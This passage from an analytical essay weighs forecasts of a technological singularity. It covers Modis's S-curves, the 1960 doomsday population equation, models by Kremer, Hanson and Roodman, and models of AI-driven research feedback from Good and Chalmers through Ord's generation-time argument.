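Modis judged that nothing comparable to DNA, nuclear energy or the internet had happened since the 1990s, and concluded that the exponential forecast had failed. But that forecast differs somewhat from Kurzweil's. Modis's curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years, so each interval between milestones is about half the previous one. The curve implies infinitely many milestones by about 2022. Kurzweil rejects this kind of finite-time singularity.

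The criticism still has some force. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that paradigm shifts took only a few years and that this time was halving every decade, which implies many shifts by now. Someone who counts smartphones, gene editing and language models as paradigm shifts could say that Kurzweil was right, but nobody has a rule for deciding whether such things are as important as the discovery of DNA's structure.

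Modis has also revised his own forecast. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a major milestone, ten years before his logistic curve had predicted one. He refitted the curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and moved the next milestone after AI from 2078 to about 2050–2052. The 14 milestones came from a pool of 128 events, 25 of which ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked. He still places the peak of complexity around the present. But in the earlier study, the logistic and exponential curves fitted about equally well except at the latest point, so the data can hardly show which curve the future will follow.

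In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) also made the more general claim that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. The "knee", where growth starts to look explosive, can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. By then the S-curve is already 13% below the exponential it initially followed. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis inferred that growth after the knee can be only about tenfold.

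This inference depends on being able to locate the knee. As Kurzweil noted in his reply to Kelly, an exponential has no knee because it looks the same everywhere. The apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. The inference also doesn't apply to a chain of S-curves, in which each new method raises the ceiling. Modis is probably right that growth ends eventually, and Kurzweil agrees, although he expects physical limits to matter only after this century. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) says Kurzweil thinks they disagree about when the curves will level off. It also points out that Modis's faith in S-curves needs as much scrutiny as Kurzweil's faith in exponentials.

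### Allen's complexity brake

Even if computing keeps getting cheaper, faster hardware may not lead to greater intelligence. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2011) that human-level AI needs new software, which requires a deep scientific understanding of the brain. Progress towards that understanding is slowed by what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further. Progress also depends on insights that nobody can schedule.

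Allen and Greaves added that Kurzweil's law merely describes past trends, and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied within about a week, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprinted the main passages from both sides. Kurzweil compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, which make the behaviour of a gas highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single particle. He argued that the overall price-performance of computing likewise follows a steady path, even though individual projects are unpredictable.

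The comparison shows that a regular trend can emerge from irregular parts, but not that this trend will continue. Physicists can explain why the averages hold for a gas, and can repeat the experiment as often as they like. The history of computing has happened only once, and its regularity has other possible explanations. Kurzweil's own 2001 essay quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, describing Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. Such goals can keep an industry on schedule for decades, but they don't guarantee that the next improvement is physically possible or affordable.

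Kurzweil also argued that the brain is simpler than Allen and Greaves supposed. After compression, the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections individually, so the brain must repeat patterns many times. But a short description can be hard to understand. A few lines of computer code can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them, and the genome functions only inside a living cell, which supplies much of the machinery.

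Kurzweil's most effective reply was that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain works. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to the necessary software in Allen's argument: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Slow progress in neuroscience is mainly an obstacle to the first. Since 2011, researchers have made most of their progress in AI by training large neural networks on data, with little help from brain science. This undermines the link Allen and Greaves drew between neuroscience and AI. It also departs from the route Kurzweil considered most compelling in 2001, copying the brain's design from detailed scans.

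### Medicine, energy and transport

The complexity brake may describe other fields better. Allen and Greaves named cancer research and nuclear fusion as areas where discovery does not accelerate smoothly. Kurzweil maintained in 2001 that his law covers all technology, but he said it was precisely measurable in information technologies, and most of his graphs came from those.

In medicine, genome sequencing sped up while drug development became less efficient. Kurzweil cited the Human Genome Project, which finished ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, although critics had expected it to take thousands of years at its initial speed. Sequencing a genome is largely a matter of collecting and processing data. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Jack Scannell and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research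 spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Computing became vastly cheaper over the same period, but drug development is not mainly data processing, and researchers still had to wait to see how patients responded.

Solar power looks more like computing. The price of solar panels fell by more than 99% between the mid-1970s and 2019, largely because manufacturers made more of them and learned to make them more cheaply. Steep, sustained falls in cost are therefore not unique to information technology. But a typical commercial panel already turns more than a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity, so its efficiency can double at most twice more.

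Air travel has barely sped up in more than sixty years. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about the same speed as today's airliners. Engineers have used better computers to design safer aircraft that burn less fuel, but drag still rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde carried passengers at twice that speed from 1976, but airlines retired it in 2003 without a successor.

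## Do population and output over the long run point to a singularity?

Unlike lists of milestones, estimates of world population and output do not require anyone to decide which events were important. Over most of the last 12,000 years, both seem to have grown faster than exponentially, taking less time to double as they became larger. Several researchers have fitted hyperbolas to the estimates, and some of these curves reach infinity this century.

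### The doomsday equation

The most famous of the curves reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 in *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960). Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that humans are an exception because they can communicate and so work together against nature. A larger population may therefore be better at keeping its members alive, and its percentage growth rate may rise with its size.

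The fitted formula for population N in year t was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This solves the growth equation with r at about 2. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date, so a doubling that began in the year 1 would take about a thousand years, and one that began in 1960 would take 34.

The formula matched the 24 estimates with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Their own margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day they named, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke.

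| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years, von Foerster's formula slightly underestimated the world's population. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), noted that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. The actual population fell below the formula's estimate in the mid-1990s, and by 2020 the estimate was more than three times the true figure. On the predicted date, November 13, 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people.

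### Why the curve broke

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since fallen by half. Because the population had started out above the forecast curve, the break from hyperbolic growth took about 25 years to show up in the totals. Someone who checked only the totals in 1990 would have thought the forecast was too low.

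Growth slowed because of the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Deaths fall first, especially among children, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve, and population grows quickly until parents start having fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes the later fall in births partly to contraception and the move to cities, and cites a United Nations projection that world population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. The average number of children per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

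Von Foerster and colleagues had called for roughly this change. They wanted a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the average family to just over two children, and mentioned taxes and laws as possible means. Family size has since fallen most of the way to that level, and most countries did not use compulsion.

Biology would have kept population from following the curve even if families had stayed large. By January 2025, the formula implied growth of 53% a year, which would require more than one birth a year for every woman and girl alive. A hyperbola that fits two thousand years of human population must therefore fail in the last few decades before its final date.

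### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer worked out a more exact mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and tested it on population estimates going back a million years. His model is a loop with three steps.

**More people produce more ideas.** An idea differs from a plough or a field because any number of people can use it at once. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can use, technology A improves at a percentage rate proportional to population P:

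(1/A) dA/dt = gP

Kremer wrote output as Y = AP^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population, and α is between 0 and 1. New ideas raise output by increasing A. Extra workers also raise output, but each adds less than the one before because the amount of land is fixed.

**Output supports more people.** Kremer followed the economist Thomas Malthus in assuming that whenever income per person rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back. Income per person, Y/P, therefore stays constant in the long run. Since Y/P equals AP^(α−1), population must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is one half, for example, doubling the level of technology lets the land support four times as many people.

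Put together, the steps give

dP/dt = (g/(1−α)) P²

This is the growth equation with r equal to 2, close to the value von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve. Kremer's own estimates from the historical data ranged from 2.0 to 2.2, depending on the version.

Kremer's model predicts that when regions lose contact with one another, the larger ones, which begin with more people, should develop better technology and eventually support more people per square kilometre. Rising seas isolated several regions at the end of the last ice age by cutting the land bridges that had joined the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island to other land. If the number of people had no effect on ideas, a region's size should not have affected its later progress.

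Evidence from around 1500, close to when Europeans renewed contact, broadly fits. Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and roughly five people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities and farming and about 0.4 people per square kilometre. Australia, where people hunted and gathered, had about 0.03. The few thousand Tasmanians lacked even some mainland Australian tools, such as the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

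This is good evidence that very small, isolated populations struggle to develop or even keep technology. It is weaker evidence for the exact equation, because there are only five cases and the regions differed in more than size. Much of Australia is desert, and Eurasia had most of the large animals that people could domesticate. A stronger test would compare growth over time in each region, but Roodman considered this and found the data inadequate. Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, and the estimates for the Americas before 1500 are too few and uncertain.

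The demographic transition breaks the third step of Kremer's loop, because for the last century or more families have tended to have fewer children as they became richer. Kremer accounted for this in a fuller version of the model, in which population growth falls once income is high enough. The early part of the loop could still have caused the long acceleration, but extra output no longer produces extra people as hyperbolic growth requires.

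### A sequence of growth modes

The same estimates may describe a series of exponentials rather than a hyperbola. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), a working paper revised until 2000, fits estimates of world output over two million years with a model of a few long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by jumps to a much faster rate.

| Mode | When it became the largest part of the economy | Doubling time |
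|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry looks strange because Hanson's formula lets one mode replace another suddenly or gradually. In the fit, the change to farming is sharp and the change to industry is very slow, so industrial growth was still mixed with the older kind in 2000. A simpler version that adds four exponentials gives the latest mode a doubling time of 15 years.

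Hanson suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This would explain why people did not industrialise thousands of years earlier. If so, steady growth within a mode is not evidence against another jump.

Hanson estimated how fast the next mode would grow by assuming that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. A third estimate of 2.1 weeks came from comparing foraging with the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years, which is not economic growth. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century,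 with a doubling time measured in days.

The timing is much less certain than these figures suggest. One way of extending the pattern put the next mode in 1976 or 1996, and another put it around 2070. When Hanson repeated the exercise with data up to 1900, the estimated doubling time for industry barely changed, but the date when it would become the largest part of the economy moved from 2020 to about 2060. In a later blog post, *Flexible Law Wins*, he still expected a jump within about a century, and thought it would take only about five years once it began.

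The world economy's record since 2000 counts against the fitted curve. The curve puts the midpoint of the change to industry in 2020 and implies growth of about 5.5% a year at that point. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. This gap weakens the forecast of a doubling time of one or two weeks, because that forecast starts from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never approached. It does not refute the idea of growth modes, since the four-exponential version fits recent growth better.

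The growth modes fitted the past better than a hyperbola did, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10% for Hanson's best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But a model with more adjustable parameters can nearly always fit past data more closely, and the four-exponential version has eight, while a simple hyperbola has three. Roodman pointed out that extending the series of modes forever would also lead to a singularity, because each mode would take far less time than the last. Hanson did not know how many faster modes were possible after the next one, but thought that growth would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades.

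### Adding randomness to the hyperbola

Plagues, wars and the luck of invention might have moved the course of history by centuries, but the earlier hyperbolas left no room for them. The technical paper behind Roodman's essay did. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a model that can be written informally as

percentage growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

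Here Y is world output, and δ covers steady gains or losses from outside the loop, such as machines wearing out. B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the level of output. The r in the growth equation equals 1 + B, so any B above 0 can produce a finite-time singularity.

Roodman fitted the model to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019 and found a B of 0.55, so r is about 1.55. With this B, the growth rate tended to rise by a little under half each time output doubled. *Does economic history point toward a singularity* states the hyperbolic hypothesis as a stronger feedback, in which the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century. That would require a B of 1. Both values lead to a singularity, but the approach is slower with the lower one.

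With the random shocks, the model can generate alternative histories. Half of those that start in 10,000 BC reach infinite output by 1527. For those that start from actual output in 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the chance of never reaching infinite output is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity only one of several possible outcomes.

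That estimate holds only if the equation is right, so it should not be read as the probability of a real explosion. Roodman tested the equation by fitting the model to the data before each date and checking how unusual the next figure was. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in over 90% of the simulated histories, so the industrial revolution was more than an ordinary fluctuation around the long-run curve. The figures since 1990 were unusually low. The model therefore failed to predict either the largest acceleration in the record or the relatively steady growth that followed.

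Other series give very different dates. When Roodman used population alone, the median moved to 2175. When he used output per person, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC. He considered the model less suitable for these series, since output per person does not reinvest in itself. Even so, the date varies too much between closely related measures to be a dependable forecast.

Roodman used the 2047 date to compare the long-run pattern with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, not as his own prediction. He concluded that this expectation understates how unstable the economy could be. That instability could lead to collapse as well as explosive growth. In one simulation, economic activity used up natural resources faster than they recovered, and output rose explosively before crashing to zero. Roodman treated the simulation as an illustration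 because it did not allow people to change their behaviour as resources ran short.

### How much can ancient data show?

These fits all depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. One set of error ranges that Roodman used puts world population within 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Historians' estimates usually agree to within about 30%, but this agreement is less reassuring because historians often copied or adjusted one another's figures.

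The formula of von Foerster and colleagues gives about 95 million people for the year 1, about 44 per cent below the estimate of 170 million that Kremer used. A curve that misses one set of ancient estimates by this much can fit another to within a few per cent.

Estimates of ancient output add little information to estimates of population. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplied about four million people by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. Most of the apparent growth in output before 1500 therefore reflects growth in the population estimates. This is reasonable if most people lived near subsistence, but it means the output estimates for that period are not an independent check on the population trend.

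The figures for earlier periods are worse. Hanson's foraging mode rests partly on an estimate that half a million people were living between one million and 500,000 BC. Roodman found that the source's assumptions about land area and density give 9.65 million, about twenty times as many. Kenneth Weiss, the anthropologist responsible for the estimate, quickly accepted that there was probably an error when Roodman contacted him. The larger number would exceed the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, so it would be inconsistent with the smooth growth that Hanson fitted to the whole foraging period.

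The data still support a broad acceleration despite these problems. Population could not have doubled every few decades in ancient times, or there would have been far more people by 1700 than anyone thinks possible. But the data cannot show whether growth accelerated steadily for thousands of years, as in a hyperbola, or stayed low until a few large jumps. This matters more than the exact dates, because only steady acceleration would by itself imply that another speed-up is coming.

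### Steady growth and harder ideas

Rich countries have the best records, and their growth has not accelerated for a long time. Output per person in the United States has grown about 1.7% a year on average since 1820. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) found that growth in world output stopped being hyperbolic around 1950, slowed, and then became exponential.

Even exponential growth may be too optimistic an assumption. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It finds that across countries and periods, productivity tends to rise by a similar amount each year instead of a similar percentage. That corresponds to an r of 0 in the growth equation, although the paper covers recent productivity and not output since the Stone Age.

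Part of the reason may be that new ideas take more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb treated growth as the product of research effort and research productivity, or growth per unit of effort. In the United States, research effort rose about 23-fold after the 1930s while growth did not rise, so they estimate that research productivity fell by a factor of about 41, or more than 5% a year. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

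These results help explain why growth has been steady instead of accelerating. Ord describes an earlier model by Charles Jones in which technology alone runs into diminishing returns, and exponential growth continues only because the population, and with it the number of people looking for ideas, also grows exponentially. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson concludes that people who accept such a model should not be surprised that growth has not risen since 1880.

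But steady growth also needs explaining. Roodman pointed out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. Standard growth models often produce a constant rate only because economists assume that technology or labour grows at a fixed rate. Two centuries of steady growth could be a pause in a longer acceleration, or a period in which more education and larger research budgets happened to offset slower population growth and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

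Even if new ideas become harder to find, output could still explode, because a richer world can pay for more research. Roodman adapted the method of Bloom and his co-authors to his own model and found that, with each doubling of technology, a given research budget adds about one-eighth as much to technology as before. Output in that model still explodes as long as this fraction stays above about one five-hundredth.

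However, this result assumes that extra output also leads to extra people. Suppose population instead grows independently of output. With Roodman's other illustrative values unchanged, an explosion under the same stability condition requires the figure to stay above about a third. An eighth is far too low, so growth settles at a rate set by population growth. Falling research productivity and the demographic transition together can stop an explosion that neither would stop alone.

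### Could AI restore the loop?

If the loop broke because extra output stopped leading to more people, machines that do people's work could restore it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, argued that one theory explains both the long acceleration in growth and its modern steadiness. For thousands of years, societies could turn extra output into more workers, more tools and better technology. Then birth rates fell, and extra output no longer led to more workers. With sufficiently capable AI, societies could add the equivalent of workers by building more machines, and many growth models would again predict explosive growth.

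The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument about research in the blog post *1960* (2019). He argued that slower population growth cancelled von Foerster's singularity by slowing the supply of researchers. He suggested that AI could bring the singularity back by turning money directly into researchers.

The argument works only if AI can replace researchers, not just help them. If people must still do one essential part of the work, such as judging which results to trust, the number of people will still limit how fast research advances. Even replacing researchers may not be enough if progress depends on scarce equipment or experiments that take years, because additional ideas would have to wait to be tested.

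AI researchers would also have to become numerous or productive enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At the rate measured for the United States, research effort has to double about every 13 years just to keep growth constant. This is hard for a human workforce but less so for machines, provided they are cheap enough and their owners keep spending the proceeds on more research instead of consuming them.

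A feedback loop restored by AI would not follow the old curve. The human population can grow by only a few per cent a year, and a child takes about two decades to become a researcher, whereas a company can copy a working AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it. The loop's speed would depend on how quickly people can build those computers and how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. The historical series includes neither factor, so a date such as 2047 gives almost no guidance about when an AI-driven acceleration would begin.

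## Would machines that design better machines improve ever faster?

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this proviso.

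The argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last and how long it would take to build. A machine that was better at design than its makers might still need ten years to produce a successor that was 1% better. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's "unquestionably" as an example of assuming that fully automating research is enough to cause an explosion. It might not be, because improvements might become harder to find or some other input might run short.

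### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics could say exactly which part they reject. It has three premises:

- **Equivalence.** People will create human-level AI.
- **Extension.** Soon afterwards there will be AI+, which surpasses every human.
- **Amplification.** Soon after that there will be AI++, or superintelligence.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, or active efforts to prevent their development.

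He offered two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed a lot of luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

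Whether people can improve the method that produces the first human-level AI to make more intelligent AI depends on the method. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Whole brain emulation has a similar limit, since a perfect copy of a brain could run faster than the original but would be only as intelligent. Machine learning is different because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The premise that the method can be extended looks stronger now than it did in 2010, since AI companies have come to rely on machine learning.

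The argument rests mostly on amplification. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some margin. If this also makes it a better designer, it can build a successor that exceeds it by a similar margin, and the successor can do the same. This reasoning depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

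The outcome depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. The thesis has to hold only until the machines reach superintelligence.

The only evidence Chalmers gave for the thesis was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. The difference in their design abilities seemed fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad objected that the comparison comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the returns stay high. He also objected that Chalmers switched from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries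 may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

Both criticisms are right, so this example gives the thesis very little support, though the thesis may still be true. Whether gains shrink from one generation to the next is an empirical question, and answering it requires a model of how research effort turns into progress.

### Solomonoff's model

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years and attributed this to the work of computer scientists. Once artificial computer scientists were as numerous as human ones, he reasoned, the research community would be twice as large and the cost would halve every two years.

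His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and starts at 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is annual spending on AI researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The constant a is about 0.173, which makes x double every four years if the community does not grow.

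Cheaper computing lets the same budget buy more artificial researchers, who then make computing cheaper still. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term eventually dominates, so the community grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a finite date.

| Annual spending (R) | Years until the model gives infinity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 21.5 |

Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the infinity less than fivefold, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

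Later writers, including Yudkowsky and Ord, usually describe a simpler model in which computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' own working time. Once machines do the research, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the doublings take 2, 1, 1/2 … years and add up to four years, as in Chalmers's example of self-improving machines. The original model has no such fixed series because it also depends on how much people spend on machines.

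Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. He still thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. To show the effect, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year.

He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling, because past declines had required a series of radically new technologies. The second equation also makes a stronger assumption, that a researcher always adds the same percentage to computing power per dollar, no matter how advanced computers already are. But keeping Moore's law going took far more researchers over time, as the previous section described.

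Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made a similar assumption thirty years later. Bostrom described the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further gain. To get hyperbolic growth, he assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, citing the regular doubling of computer capacity under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objected that the effort had not been constant, and that doubling a computer's capacity does not necessarily double its intelligence. The first objection alone removes the historical support for falling recalcitrance. A more careful model has to allow for ideas getting harder to find.

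### Does AI labour grow faster than the difficulty?

Recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

In applications to AI, A usually measures the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it can do with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour. The other two symbols each represent a different obstacle.

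- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because they duplicate one another's work or have trouble coordinating.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes the next 1% improvement about 1.4 times as hard.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth is slower than exponential. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of past software progress agree that such progress would not accelerate without some additional feedback.

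AI can supply that feedback if it can do the researchers' work. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

Ord showed that this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining (r > 1) when λ > β, meaning that the research workforce becomes more productive faster than the remaining problems become harder.

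If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency makes the workforce about 1.62 times as productive and the next percentage gain about 1.41 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by about 15% with every doubling. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by about 13% with every doubling.

These small differences compound. With k = 0.5 a year and A starting at 1, the solutions are

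r = 1.2: A = (1 − 0.1t)^−5

r = 0.8: A = (1 + 0.1t)^5

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

After one year the fastest case is only about 5% ahead of the slowest. By year 9 it is about 4,000 times as high.

This model describes a growing number of equally capable researchers, not machines getting smarter, so Ord suggested calling the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regarded it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the model assumes AI can do all of the research, not just help with it.

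### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from researchers at Forethought. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. They based this on evidence about how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms.

The letter r can also stand for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, when research effort doubles. The threshold is 1 for both meanings of r, because λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values otherwise differ. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the ratio between about 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of about 1.2. If researchers work perfectly in parallel (λ = 1), these figures correspond to growth-equation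 exponents from −0.5 to 1.7, with a central value of about 1.17.

At the low end of the range, full automation of AI research would produce a burst of progress that soon fades. At the high end, progress would speed up sharply until it hit some other limit. The central value is only just above the threshold, so a modest error in the data could change the conclusion.

The two Forethought papers cannot confirm each other either, because both rely heavily on one earlier set of estimates, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledged. The past data also come from a period when computing power grew along with the number of researchers. If much of the progress in algorithms came from running larger experiments, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and multiplying researchers while the number of chips stays fixed would achieve less than the estimates imply.

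Even an accurate estimate would describe only the range of efficiency that researchers have already covered. Ord pointed out that whether growth reaches infinity depends on returns at every later level, so nobody can settle the question from finite data. Because returns could change later, a value above 1 is only limited evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 is only limited evidence against one.

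### The time each generation takes

Delay can stop growth from reaching infinity. AI development involves a lot of delay, because a company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next one. In a paper published in August 2026, Ord called the length of one such round the "generation time" and proved a theorem about when growth in separate rounds can reach infinity in a finite time.

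Machines that design better machines would reach infinite capability in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The time between generations must shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the gains in capability over those generations must add up to infinity.

For example, suppose the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so only finitely many generations finish before any given date. Capability is therefore finite at every date, even if each generation improves on the last by an astronomical factor. If the generations instead take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many finish within two years, and capability becomes infinite even if each generation adds only one unit.

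In Ord's model, whether improvement reaches infinity depends almost entirely on how quickly each generation of machines can produce the next. This is surprising because discussions of an intelligence explosion usually concentrate on how much better each generation is.

He thought it very unlikely that anyone could shorten generation times without limit. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but these tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the improvements would soon run out. Training a better base model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

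A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it still allows enormous growth. Suppose the first generation takes six months, each later one takes 10% less time than the last, and each raises capability by half. Infinitely many generations would fit into five years. If no generation can take less than a month, the first 17 generations take about 50 months and raise capability nearly a thousandfold. Capability then grows about 130-fold a year, reaching about 57,000 times its starting level five years after the start.

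In this example, growth settles into a very fast exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum, because every generation brings the same percentage gain. If the percentage gains keep rising, growth remains super-exponential even with a fixed generation time, but capability never becomes infinite at a finite date. Capability growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is therefore not enough to show that a finite-time singularity is coming.

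Ord sketched a plausible sequence based on these limits. Progress begins as an exponential at the pace of human research, then becomes super-exponential as AI takes over more of the work and shortens each generation. This explosion is temporary, and progress settles into a much steeper exponential at machine speed. It levels off as capability approaches some ceiling.

Researchers disagree about how low the minimum would be. Eth and Davidson accepted that training an AI system from scratch takes months and that many algorithmic improvements require expensive experiments, but they expected developers to find ways around both problems. They noted that more efficient algorithms have also made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could get progressively faster. However, a company that uses a tenfold gain in efficiency to finish training ten times sooner cannot also use that gain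 to train a much larger model.

### Objections to any explosion

Thorstad is the most thorough recent critic of the singularity hypothesis. He attacks an ambitious version, in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead. Two of them, if correct, could mean that an explosion never starts.

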